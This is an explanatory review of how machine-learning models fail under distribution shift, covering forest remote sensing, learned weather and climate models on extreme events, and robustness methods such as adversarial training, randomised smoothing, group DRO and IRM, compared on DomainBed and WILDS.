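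A species classifier can only choose among the species in its training data, so it misidentifies every tree of a new species. Label shift can be as damaging. The accuracy of the Northern European radar model mentioned at the beginning would drop from 77% to 26%, its balanced accuracy, in a forest where all its species were equally common, assuming it still recognised each one as well as before.

Crown detectors outline single trees in images from drones or aircraft. Conifers often have pointed crowns with dark gaps between them, while the crowns of broadleaved trees can merge into a continuous surface, so a detector trained on conifers may join or split broadleaved crowns. A detector trained on sharp images may also make errors on coarser ones. A crown five metres wide covers about 2,000 pixels at 10 cm resolution but about 80 at 50 cm, too few to show the branches and leaf clusters the detector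 may depend on.

These mechanisms give reasons to expect errors but do not predict their size. Measuring the errors requires field plots or hand-drawn outlines of tree crowns from the new forest and, when the sensor changes, images of the same trees from both sensors.

### Misplaced plots and old inventories

Training requires matching each plot to the right pixels, which is difficult under a canopy because it weakens navigation signals. If the recorded position of a circular plot with a radius of 15 metres is off by 10 metres, 58% of the plot lies inside the recorded circle. At 20 metres the overlap falls to 22%, and at 30 metres or more there is none. The model then learns to link the biomass of one group of trees to the image of another. This hardly matters in a uniform forest, but at a forest edge the recorded position of a plot full of large trees may fall in a meadow. Averaging over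 one-kilometre squares, as in central Africa, makes these errors matter much less but hides local detail.

A second problem is that plot records and satellite images can date from different years. Crews collected the central African data between the early 2000s and the 2010s, and the satellite averages covered 2000 to 2010. Ploton and colleagues removed 736 squares where fire or substantial forest loss might have changed the forest between the two measurements. Slow growth is harder to filter out. If a young forest gains 5 tonnes per hectare each year and every plot record is ten years older than the image, the model learns to predict 50 tonnes per hectare too little. No form of cross-validation will reveal this error, because held-out plots from the same inventory are equally out of date.

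## What has happened in weather and climate prediction?

Weather services traditionally forecast by solving the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid in short time steps. Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten these physics-based models on most standard scores, using a small fraction of the computing power. But those scores average over the whole globe and all days, while people most need good forecasts on the rare days with extreme weather. Researchers disagree about how well the neural networks do on such days, partly because they measure it in different ways.

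### How a learned weather model works

The training data come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model to fill the gaps. Most developers use ERA5, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Let x(t) be the state of the atmosphere at time t, meaning the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every grid point and several heights. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the network's task as

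x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)),

where Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours and the training data cover about 40 years. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast needs 40 of them, and only the first starts from real data.

Many of these networks are deterministic, meaning they give a single forecast, and developers often train them to minimise squared error. This rewards predicting the average of all possible outcomes. If a storm will drop 60 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal odds for each, the best forecast by this measure is 30 mm for both, which is wrong for each. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison organised through the World Meteorological Organization, found that learned models' ten-day forecasts for 2024 were highly accurate but unphysically smooth. Newer probabilistic models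 instead produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that are each meant to be realistic.

Both deterministic and probabilistic machine learning models do very well on average scores. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), the deterministic model GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast (HRES) on 90% of 1,380 measures. The probabilistic model GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (IFS-ENS) on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

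Forty years of data contain few examples of the rarest events. An event that occurs once in 150 years on average has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in 42 years of records. A warming climate adds covariate shift by moving temperatures beyond the range of the training data. The equations in a physics-based model are not limited to that range, although the model also contains approximations that people have tuned to past weather.

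### Learning from storms elsewhere

Sun and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) tested the effect of missing extremes by retraining a learned model, FourCastNet, without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-point scale. The retrained model could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, the Atlantic or the Pacific, from the training data, the model had skill at forecasting category 5 storms everywhere, including in that basin.

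*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model could forecast an event stronger than any on record at a given place. The model could extrapolate from weaker events there, or apply what it learned from equally strong events elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation. The cyclone experiment is evidence for translocation and against extrapolation.

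They then studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Averaged over a 100 by 100 km box, it brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model AIFS both forecast a peak of more than 50 mm. FuXi got the timing and location right but forecast only about 25 mm. FuXi's one-day forecast reached 44 mm, so much of the shortfall came from smoothing that worsens with lead time rather than from the rarity of the event.

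GraphCast's training data contained many storms of the same type as the Dubai storm, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether the model had used them, the researchers capped the rainfall of those storms at 30 mm per 12 hours, left the Dubai data unchanged and trained the model further. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the large-scale winds and pressure correctly, and its global accuracy on 72 other dates hardly changed.

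This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain in one region to others, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The model learned from the altered data that rain in heavy storms stops at 30 mm, which a model that had never seen such storms would not have learned. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it removed the storms from the training data and trained the network from scratch.

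GraphCast also had trouble with extremes within its training range. The five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023 brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. All these comparisons use ERA5 as the truth, though its rainfall data are imperfect. The study did not compare the learned models with a physics-based one, but it notes that ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately.

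### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues published a global test of record-breaking weather in *Science Advances* in 2026. They looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke the records set at each ERA5 grid point from 1979 to 2017. Messori and colleagues report that there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020 alone. These cases are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

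GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly did better than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better than all three on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The learned models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have limited ability to extrapolate.

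In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion, first because of how the cases were selected. Suppose the best possible forecast for a town is a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. A deterministic model trained on squared error should predict 38 °C, so it never predicts a record, although one occurs in 16% of such cases. If researchers look only at the cases that break the record, the temperature averages about 41 °C and the forecast seems 3 degrees too low. If they look only at cases above 42 °C, it seems 4.7 degrees too low. An error that grows with the margin by which the record is broken therefore does not prove that the model cannot extrapolate.

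However, the selection effect does not explain why HRES did better, so some other difference between the models or the tests must. If a physics-based model's single runs scattered around 38 °C with the same standard deviation, independently of the outcome, they would be too low by the same average amount on the selected cases, and their scatter would make their squared errors larger.

One possible explanation is the choice of dataset used as the truth. Models trained on ERA5 have an advantage when forecasts are compared with ERA5. HRES has an advantage when they are compared with ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES forecasts start. Zhang and colleagues had tried to allow for this by also testing versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid.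 For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was used as the truth, but HRES had the smallest errors when the operational analysis was used. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models with either dataset. The evidence that learned models do worse than HRES on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

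The choice of scoring rule also affects which model appears better at predicting extremes. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three learned models on record-breaking events in 2022. The learned models predicted records too rarely, so most of their errors were misses. HRES predicted records more often, and its errors were mainly false alarms. HRES tended to score better when only cases in which a record occurred were counted, because this rule ignores false alarms. The learned models generally scored better under rules that cover all cases but give more weight to extremes.

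One of those rules is a version of the squared error that counts only the part beyond a threshold t. For a forecast x and an outcome y it is

(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊,

where (z)₊ is z if positive and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 40 °C, a forecast of 39 followed by 41 scores 1, and a forecast of 41 followed by 39 scores 3. The false alarm costs three times as much as the miss. If researchers score only actual records by ordinary squared error, the miss costs 4 and the false alarm nothing.

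Neither rule is right for every user. Messori and colleagues cite an analysis of temperature and wind forecasts in which HRES was more valuable when protection costs little relative to the possible loss, and AIFS was more valuable when it costs a lot.

### Ensembles beyond the record

An ensemble can assign some probability to a new record even if its average stays below the old one. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with IFS-ENS over land in 2022, with records taken from 1979 to 2021. They scored each forecast distribution by its squared distance from the outcome over the range beyond the old record. They included all cases, so both misses and false alarms counted. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles scored better than IFS-ENS.

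| | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat records | 18.0–34.4% | 1.9–10.1% |
| Cold records | 33.7–40.6% | 8.9–16.8% |

For wind two days ahead, three of the four improved the score by 15.7 to 18.9%. The fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was 29.1% worse.

A model can score better on this measure without forecasting record-breaking events better. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of the improvement by Google's WeatherNext 2 came from cases without a record, where it gave less probability to events that did not happen. When records did occur, its full forecast distribution was 3.1% worse than that of IFS-ENS. For the other three, 54 to 58% of the improvement came from cases without a record. The year had only 28 cases of heat more than two local standard deviations beyond the old record.

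The results again depended on which dataset was taken as the truth. Against the operational analysis, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than IFS-ENS for temperatures just above the heat record, though most did better further above it. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that learned ensembles forecast record heat better than IFS-ENS in all regions and at all lead times considered. Weather station observations, which provide a more independent check, confirmed the result.

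Messori and colleagues still conclude from 73 peer-reviewed studies that physics-based models predict record-breaking events better than learned models do. Almost all the record-breaking tests in their review used deterministic models, so the newer results on ensembles do not directly contradict their conclusion. But the newer results do show that Zhang and colleagues' finding should not be extended to all learned models, especially for heat.

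### A test on 178 tropical cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three learned ensembles with IFS-ENS on 178 cyclones whose winds reached at least 64 knots. They tested GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5, on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. They tested FGN and an operational version of GenCast, both further trained on ECMWF's operational analysis, on 53 storms from 2025.

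The storm positions in each ensemble were turned into a smooth probability map, and the predicted location was judged by the map's probability density at the storm's observed position. The comparison covers only storms that appeared in enough members of every ensemble.

| Storms | Learned ensemble | Share of storms located better than by IFS-ENS | Strongest winds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 from 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% | Too weak at short and medium lead times |
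| 106 from 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% | Smaller average error than GenCast up to about six days |
| 41 from 2025 | GenCast, operational | 78% | Too weak at short and medium lead times |
| 41 from 2025 | FGN | about 90% | Too weak at short and medium lead times |

The score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to a storm's true position, averaged over storms, so a difference in scores can be converted into a ratio of densities. In 2025, FGN scored 12.13 and IFS-ENS 13.06, so FGN typically gave the true position about 2.5 times the density that IFS-ENS did (e^0.93). For GenCast in the earlier years, the ratio was 1.2. FGN also located the regions of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately than IFS-ENS at nearly all lead times.

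IFS-ENS predicted wind strength better. Its average error in peak wind in 2025 stayed below 10%, while FGN and GenCast forecast winds that were too weak, even after training on the operational analysis. The data are probably part of the cause, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones and a network that reproduces it accurately will do the same. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric analyses. The model's developers report better intensity forecasts than those of HAFS, a specialised regional physics-based model. WeatherNext Cyclones has an even coarser input grid than global models, so fine resolution is apparently not essential.

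These results are consistent with the experiment in which FourCastNet failed on category 5 storms. The models in the new test were trained on decades of data that included strong cyclones, and Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove any of them. The test shows that learned ensembles can forecast rare storms that resemble those in the training data, but learned models may still forecast unfamiliar behaviour poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

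### Too little response to small disturbances

Tiny differences should have large effects in the atmosphere, unlike in image classification. They grow fastest in the smallest air movements and then spread to larger ones, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

Suppose an error in the largest weather systems takes five days to ruin a forecast, an error in systems half as wide takes 2.5 days to reach the largest ones, and each further halving of the width halves the time again. The total time before the forecast is ruined is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days, which never exceeds ten, however small the first error was. If errors grew tenfold every five days regardless of their size, making the starting error ten times smaller would add five days to the forecast each time, without limit.

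Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that very small differences in initial conditions grow more slowly in Pangu-Weather than in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed this in 2026 with several kinds of network. In their tests, very small differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models but only slowly in the learned ones. With larger initial differences, both types of model behaved similarly. The learned models are therefore still chaotic, but they lack the very fast growth from small scales.

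Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They tested the idea on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables linked to 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables at long intervals forecast well but lacked the butterfly effect. In networks of the same design, trained with the same loss on all variables at every time step, small initial errors grew rapidly, much as in the butterfly effect, but forecast error was about seven times as large. Since the loss was the same, training towards an average cannot be the main cause.

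Pangu-Weather has four separate networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, which made a similar test possible on real weather data. With 24-hour steps, forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days and small differences grew slowly. With one-hour steps, the differences grew quickly, but forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour network has to run 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up, and it produced small-scale variations that ERA5 barely contains. The researchers therefore do not claim that the one-hour network reproduces the real butterfly effect.

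The missing growth matters for estimates of uncertainty. Forecasters often build an ensemble by running a model from slightly different starting states, and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. If the initial differences are very small, a learned model's forecasts stay too close together and make the outcome look more certain than it is. Using such a model to estimate how much further ahead forecasts could reach with better observations would also give a wrong result.

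The damage to everyday ensemble forecasts may be limited, because real errors in the starting data are not vanishingly small. Probabilistic models also add random variation inside the network, so their spread does not depend only on the growth of initial differences. Researchers have to check against outcomes whether that spread is right. Chalumeau and colleagues found calibration errors in the learned cyclone ensembles, but physics-based ensembles have such errors too. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test of forecasts two days ahead, the physics-based IFS-ENS predicted record exceedances for the most extreme heat 8.3 times as often as they occurred in ERA5, while the learned ensembles predicted them 0.64 to 2.5 times as often.

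### Learned climate models in a warmer world

A climate model has to reproduce the statistics of weather over decades, including how they change. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight learned models from six groups. All were trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2014 and simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, with the observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice as input. The last ten years were the test period.

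The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily, so a network can use it as a shortcut to infer the date, and from that when events such as major El Niños took place.

Most of the models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based climate model, and they reproduced the effects of El Niño about as well. The comparison again uses ERA5 as the truth, which favours the learned models. The learned models tended to underestimate the day-to-day variability of most quantities other than rainfall, typically by 2 to 10%, which matters for extremes.

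Henn and colleagues then raised the sea-surface temperature everywhere by 2 and by 4 °C. Nobody has observed such a world, but physics-based models broadly agree that the air over the sea warms by about as much as the water, and that the land warms more.

| Learned models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions), DLESyM | Captured more accurately | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming on land |
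| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Captured more accurately | General warming, but no extra warming on land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle1.3, MD-1.5 | Underestimated | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling on land |

The three models that predicted cooling on land in response to a warmer ocean, which is implausible, had small errors in many historical tests. They were also the ones that underestimated recent warming, so a poor match to the historical trend was some indication of the problem. But matching the trend was not sufficient, because the two ArchesWeather models did so and still missed the extra warming on land. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) likewise calls good historical performance a necessary but insufficient condition for trusting a climate model.

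It is unclear why the models' results differed. NeuralGCM combines a neural network with physical equations, but DLESyM does not and did similarly well. DLESyM fills in land areas with sea temperatures from the surrounding ocean, so the temperatures it received for land also rose in the experiment, which may have helped. ACE2.1-ERA5 received land and sea data in much the same way as NeuralGCM but failed. An earlier version reproduced historical warming with carbon dioxide as an input, which suggests that it relied on that input for the trend.

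Even without a change in climate, a learned model can get the frequency of extremes wrong. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of output from a simplified physics-based climate model. They compared its heatwaves with those in 50,000 summers simulated by the physics-based model. The network misestimated how often heatwaves of a given strength occur, even for events expected once in a few decades. For France, its estimate was correct for events expected about once in 2,000 years, but only because the two models' curves of heatwave strength against return period happened to cross there. Its short forecasts were still good enough to identify physics-based simulations that were heading towards a heatwave. When the researchers used it only for that purpose, 400 parallel simulations gave accurate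 return periods for events as rare as once in 50,000 years.

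## Can a model be trained to withstand changes it has not seen?

Engineers can prepare a system for change by making it adaptive or robust. *Robust Processing and Learning*, a tutorial on wireless systems (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), calls a system adaptive if it adjusts to new observations, and robust if a fixed design keeps its performance within acceptable limits. In fog, an adaptive driver adjusts the lamps to the visibility, while a robust one drives slowly whatever the visibility. A developer without data from the hospital or region where a model will run can only aim for robustness.

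A model is robust if its error h(ξ) stays below a limit t for every condition ξ in a set Ξ. Developers have to choose this set before they see the new site, and each training method implies a different choice. According to Wang and colleagues, robust models usually perform worse under the expected conditions and need more computation.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. If t is a random alteration from a collection T, training minimises

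E[L(t(x), y; θ)], averaged over both the cases and the alterations.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features, because a model cannot rely on a property that changes at random while the label stays the same. If developers in the earlier X-ray example put a randomly chosen scanner mark on every copy, the mark no longer predicts the diagnosis and the model must rely on the visible sign of disease. Its accuracy drops from 95% to 85% at the training hospital but rises from 50% to 85% at the new one.

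Developers can imitate other laboratories' stains in a similar way. The light passing through tissue falls exponentially with the amount of stain, so if the tissue in a pixel lets through 50% of the red light, doubling the stain reduces this to 25%. Software can estimate the amount of each stain in a pixel, multiply it by a random factor and compute the new colour. For photographs, developers vary brightness, contrast and colour balance. To imitate other sensors, they blur images, lower the resolution, add noise or rescale individual wavelength bands of satellite images.

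The alterations must leave the right answer unchanged. Random colour changes could hide the yellowing that reveals a nutrient deficiency in a leaf, and mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side. The alterations must also resemble the changes at the new site. The network described earlier, which was trained on noisy photographs, still failed when the images were also compressed. Koh and colleagues cite mixed results on real images. Training with artificial blur improved performance on naturally blurry photographs, but a method that increased robustness on a standard photo collection consistently reduced it on satellite images.

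### Adversarial training

Adversarial training computes the most harmful alteration instead of drawing one at random. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[max L(x + δ, y; θ)], where no pixel of δ exceeds ε.

The training algorithm alternates between two steps.

1. Starting from each training input, it takes several small gradient steps that raise the loss, keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.
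2. It adjusts θ to lower the loss on these altered inputs.

With ten gradient steps in the search, each adjustment of θ takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

A linear model shows why adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy. If the classes are y = +1 and y = −1, the worst perturbation lowers y · s, the score in favour of the right class, by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). In the grey-speckle example, each pixel differed from mid-grey by an average of 0.005 in the direction of its class, so a pixel with weight w contributes at most 0.005|w| on average. An attack with ε = 0.01 subtracts 0.01|w|, more than the pixel contributes, so the model that is most accurate under attack ignores the speckle. Suppose the images also contain a large shape that identifies the class in 95% of cases and that the attack cannot hide. Adversarial training then reduces ordinary accuracy from almost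 100% to 95%, but raises accuracy under attack from almost zero to 95%.

Ford and colleagues cite observations of this loss in real networks. The formula for adversarial training only minimises the worst-case loss, and the balance between accuracy and robustness depends on the ε that the developer chooses. *TEAM* (2020), a paper on computing adversarial examples, nevertheless describes adversarial training as an optimal balance between the two.

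Adversarial training assumes that harmful changes stay within a set distance, ε, of a familiar input. In 2019, Ford and colleagues noted that many other defences had failed in later tests, and that adversarial training was the only one they knew of that a third party had confirmed. Changes slightly larger than ε still fooled networks trained this way.

Adversarial training also helps against random noise. In Ford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it increased both the distance to the nearest error and the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. Training with random noise also increased both, but it had a larger effect on the noise level and a smaller one on the distance. Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences on noisy images, because some defences make the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the nearby errors.

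### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a prediction is safe from attack. Randomised smoothing does, within a certain distance. It makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives the majority answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies. No change to the image smaller than

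R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the majority. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58, with distance defined as before.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the minority answer gains ground fastest if it occupies everything beyond a plane perpendicular to the shift. This plane must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud, by the formula used earlier for a linear model's nearest error. After a shift of length r towards the plane, the minority's share is

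Φ(r/σ − Φ⁻¹(p)),

which reaches one half exactly when r = R. For any other classifier with the same p, the majority survives at least as long.

The certificate holds for any classifier design, but the classifier has to work on noisy images, so developers usually train it on them. Increasing σ enlarges R for a given p, but it also hides details and can lower both p and accuracy. Since p is unknown, users have to estimate it. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified radius of 0.62. Certifying this one prediction takes 1,000 runs of the network.

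Such a certificate does not cover images from a new hospital, partly because the guaranteed distance is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding c to all 150,528 values of a colour photograph moves the image by c√150,528, or about 388c. A radius of 0.58 therefore covers a brightening of only 0.15% of the range, less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. A scanner that brightens every value by 1% of the range moves the image by 3.9, nearly seven times that radius.

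A new hospital also sends images of different patients, not slightly altered versions of the old images. Developers can compute a certificate for each new image, but it guarantees only that the answer is stable. If a model bases its diagnoses on a large, dark scanner mark that survives the noise, its wrong diagnoses will also have certificates.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) prepares a model for a different mixture of known groups. Instead of the average loss over all cases, it minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

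minimise over θ: max E[L(x, y; θ) | group g], with the maximum over all groups g.

During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The table compares two possible models for a population in which group A makes up 90% and group B 10%.

| | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Model 2 | 12% | 15% | 12.3% |

Ordinary training selects Model 1, while worst-group training selects Model 2. If group B's share rises to s, the average error is 5 + 35s per cent for Model 1 and 12 + 3s per cent for Model 2, so Model 2 is also better on average once group B's share exceeds about 22%. Model 2's average error cannot exceed 15% in any mixture of the two groups.

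That limit does not apply to a group absent from training. The developers must also know which group each training case belongs to, and the labels must be about equally reliable in all groups. If one clinic has many wrong labels, its loss stays high and the algorithm concentrates on fitting those labels. A large network that fits every training case has almost no loss in any group, so the algorithm has almost no differences between groups to reduce. Developers therefore have to stop training early or restrict the network in some other way.

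Group DRO is well suited to one of the WILDS datasets, in which models must recognise toxic online comments and are scored by their accuracy on the demographic group where they do worst. It raised this accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the ordinary model's average of 92.2% over all comments. Two methods designed for other purposes reached about 66%. Koh and colleagues attribute this to their software showing the minority group more often during training, so simple resampling may provide much of the benefit.

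### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that have the same relation to the outcome at every training site. It divides the model into a function φ, which turns the input into features, and a linear classifier w, which makes predictions from them. Training minimises the total loss over the sites under the condition that

w is the best possible classifier for φ(x) at every site.

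In practice, software replaces this condition with a penalty.

Suppose a model is trained on data from two hospitals where half the patients are ill. The scanner's mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases at one hospital and 75% at the other, while the sign of disease agrees in 85% at both. The presence of the mark should therefore multiply the odds of disease by 19 at the first hospital and by 3 at the second, while the presence of the sign should multiply them by about 5.7 at both. No single classifier can use the mark optimally at both hospitals, so invariant risk minimization (IRM) discards it and keeps the sign.

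If the mark agreed in 95% of cases at both hospitals, IRM would keep it, because the training data would not show that the relation can change. IRM can also reject a good feature. If 80% of patients are ill at one hospital and 20% at the other, patients with the same sign have a different probability of disease at each, so the best classifiers differ even if the disease looks identical.

IRM's advantage can also depend on having data from the test site. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with ordinary training on coloured digits. The relation between colour and label differed between sites, so colour was the kind of shortcut IRM should remove. When they chose the training settings with data from the test site, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only held-out data from the training sites, IRM reached 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. The held-out data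 contained the same shortcut, so settings that preserved it scored better on those data.

### Aligning features across sites

Alignment methods add a penalty for differences between the sites' features:

average loss + λ · (difference between the sites' feature distributions),

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses. CORAL compares the means and covariances of the features. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) include a second network that learns to identify the site from the features, while the main network learns to make this impossible. Both methods try to reduce the divergence in Ben-David's bound. They assume that a good prediction does not need anything that differs between sites, and that features aligned at the training sites will also be aligned at a new one.

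Aligning features across sites fails when the outcome is more common at one site than another. Suppose again that 80% of patients are ill at one hospital and 20% at the other. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both, any model built on them labels the same share r of patients as ill at both. Its error rate is at least |0.8 − r| at the first hospital and |0.2 − r| at the second. The two error rates add up to at least 0.6, so their average is at least 30%, however clearly the disease shows in the images. Aligning ill and healthy patients separately avoids this problem at the training sites, where the diagnoses are known.

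*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimising the loss and a penalty together, as alignment and IRM both do, can raise the training error so much that performance falls at both old and new sites. It proposes reducing the penalty as far as possible without raising the training error.

### How the methods compare with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, to compare such methods. For each dataset, they trained on all sites but one and tested on the remaining one. Every method used the same network, augmentation and number of tuning attempts. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows accuracy after tuning on data from the training sites.

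| Method | Average of seven datasets | Animals photographed by new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 47.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 48.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 47.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 47.0% |

None of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three tuning rules the researchers applied. On four datasets, their ordinary training exceeded the best published results of specialised methods. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with a published 84.5%. The researchers suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and accept that the specialised methods might also gain from these changes. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) quotes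 similar PACS results from DomainBed's published version, with 85.5% for ordinary training, 86.2% for CORAL and 83.5% for IRM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned the datasets they used, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggested testing on data from different hospitals, as WILDS later did. The next table shows how the methods performed on WILDS at new sites or, for the last three tasks, in the worst group.

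| Task | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Animals, new cameras (macro F1) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Treated cells, new batches (accuracy) | 29.9% | 28.4% | 8.2% | 23.0% |
| Wheat ears, other continents (accuracy) | 51.2% | – | – | 47.9% |
| Land use, later years (accuracy) | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
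| Wealth, new countries (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Toxic comments (accuracy) | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

Apart from the comments, the only gain is CORAL's 1.8 points for animals. The tumour results varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the differences in that row could be due to chance, but IRM's drops for animals and cells are too large to be chance. Koh and colleagues point out that CORAL was designed for cases where unlabelled data from the new site are available, and group DRO for cases where the mixture of known groups changes.

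### Newer methods

Much larger gains were reported for some later methods, but repeat experiments have not confirmed all of them. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeated several experiments on the camera photographs in DomainBed. One method, IB-ERM, had a published accuracy of 56.4%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary training. When the researchers ran both, IB-ERM reached 50.3% and ordinary training 49.0%.

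Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements, which understates some of their results. In recognising kitchen activities from video, sound and motion, the best method reached 68.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. In diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, the figures were 78.2% and 69.9%.

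The finding that no method is consistently best is better supported. A method called MBCD had the highest average accuracy on kitchen activities for two of the four combinations of inputs, but it came last on motors, below ordinary training. Choosing the best of eight methods after seeing the test results also exaggerates the accuracy a developer could expect. Even the best method on motors was far less accurate than a network trained on data from the test conditions, which reached 99.9%. All the methods lost accuracy when an input was corrupted or missing, as happens when a sensor fails.

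### What large pretrained models add

Pretraining on more varied data has raised benchmark scores more than the specialised methods have. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a simple linear classifier reached 95.0% accuracy on the PACS benchmark using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Giving the classifier information about the image style raised accuracy to 96.8%, but it helped little with the largest models.

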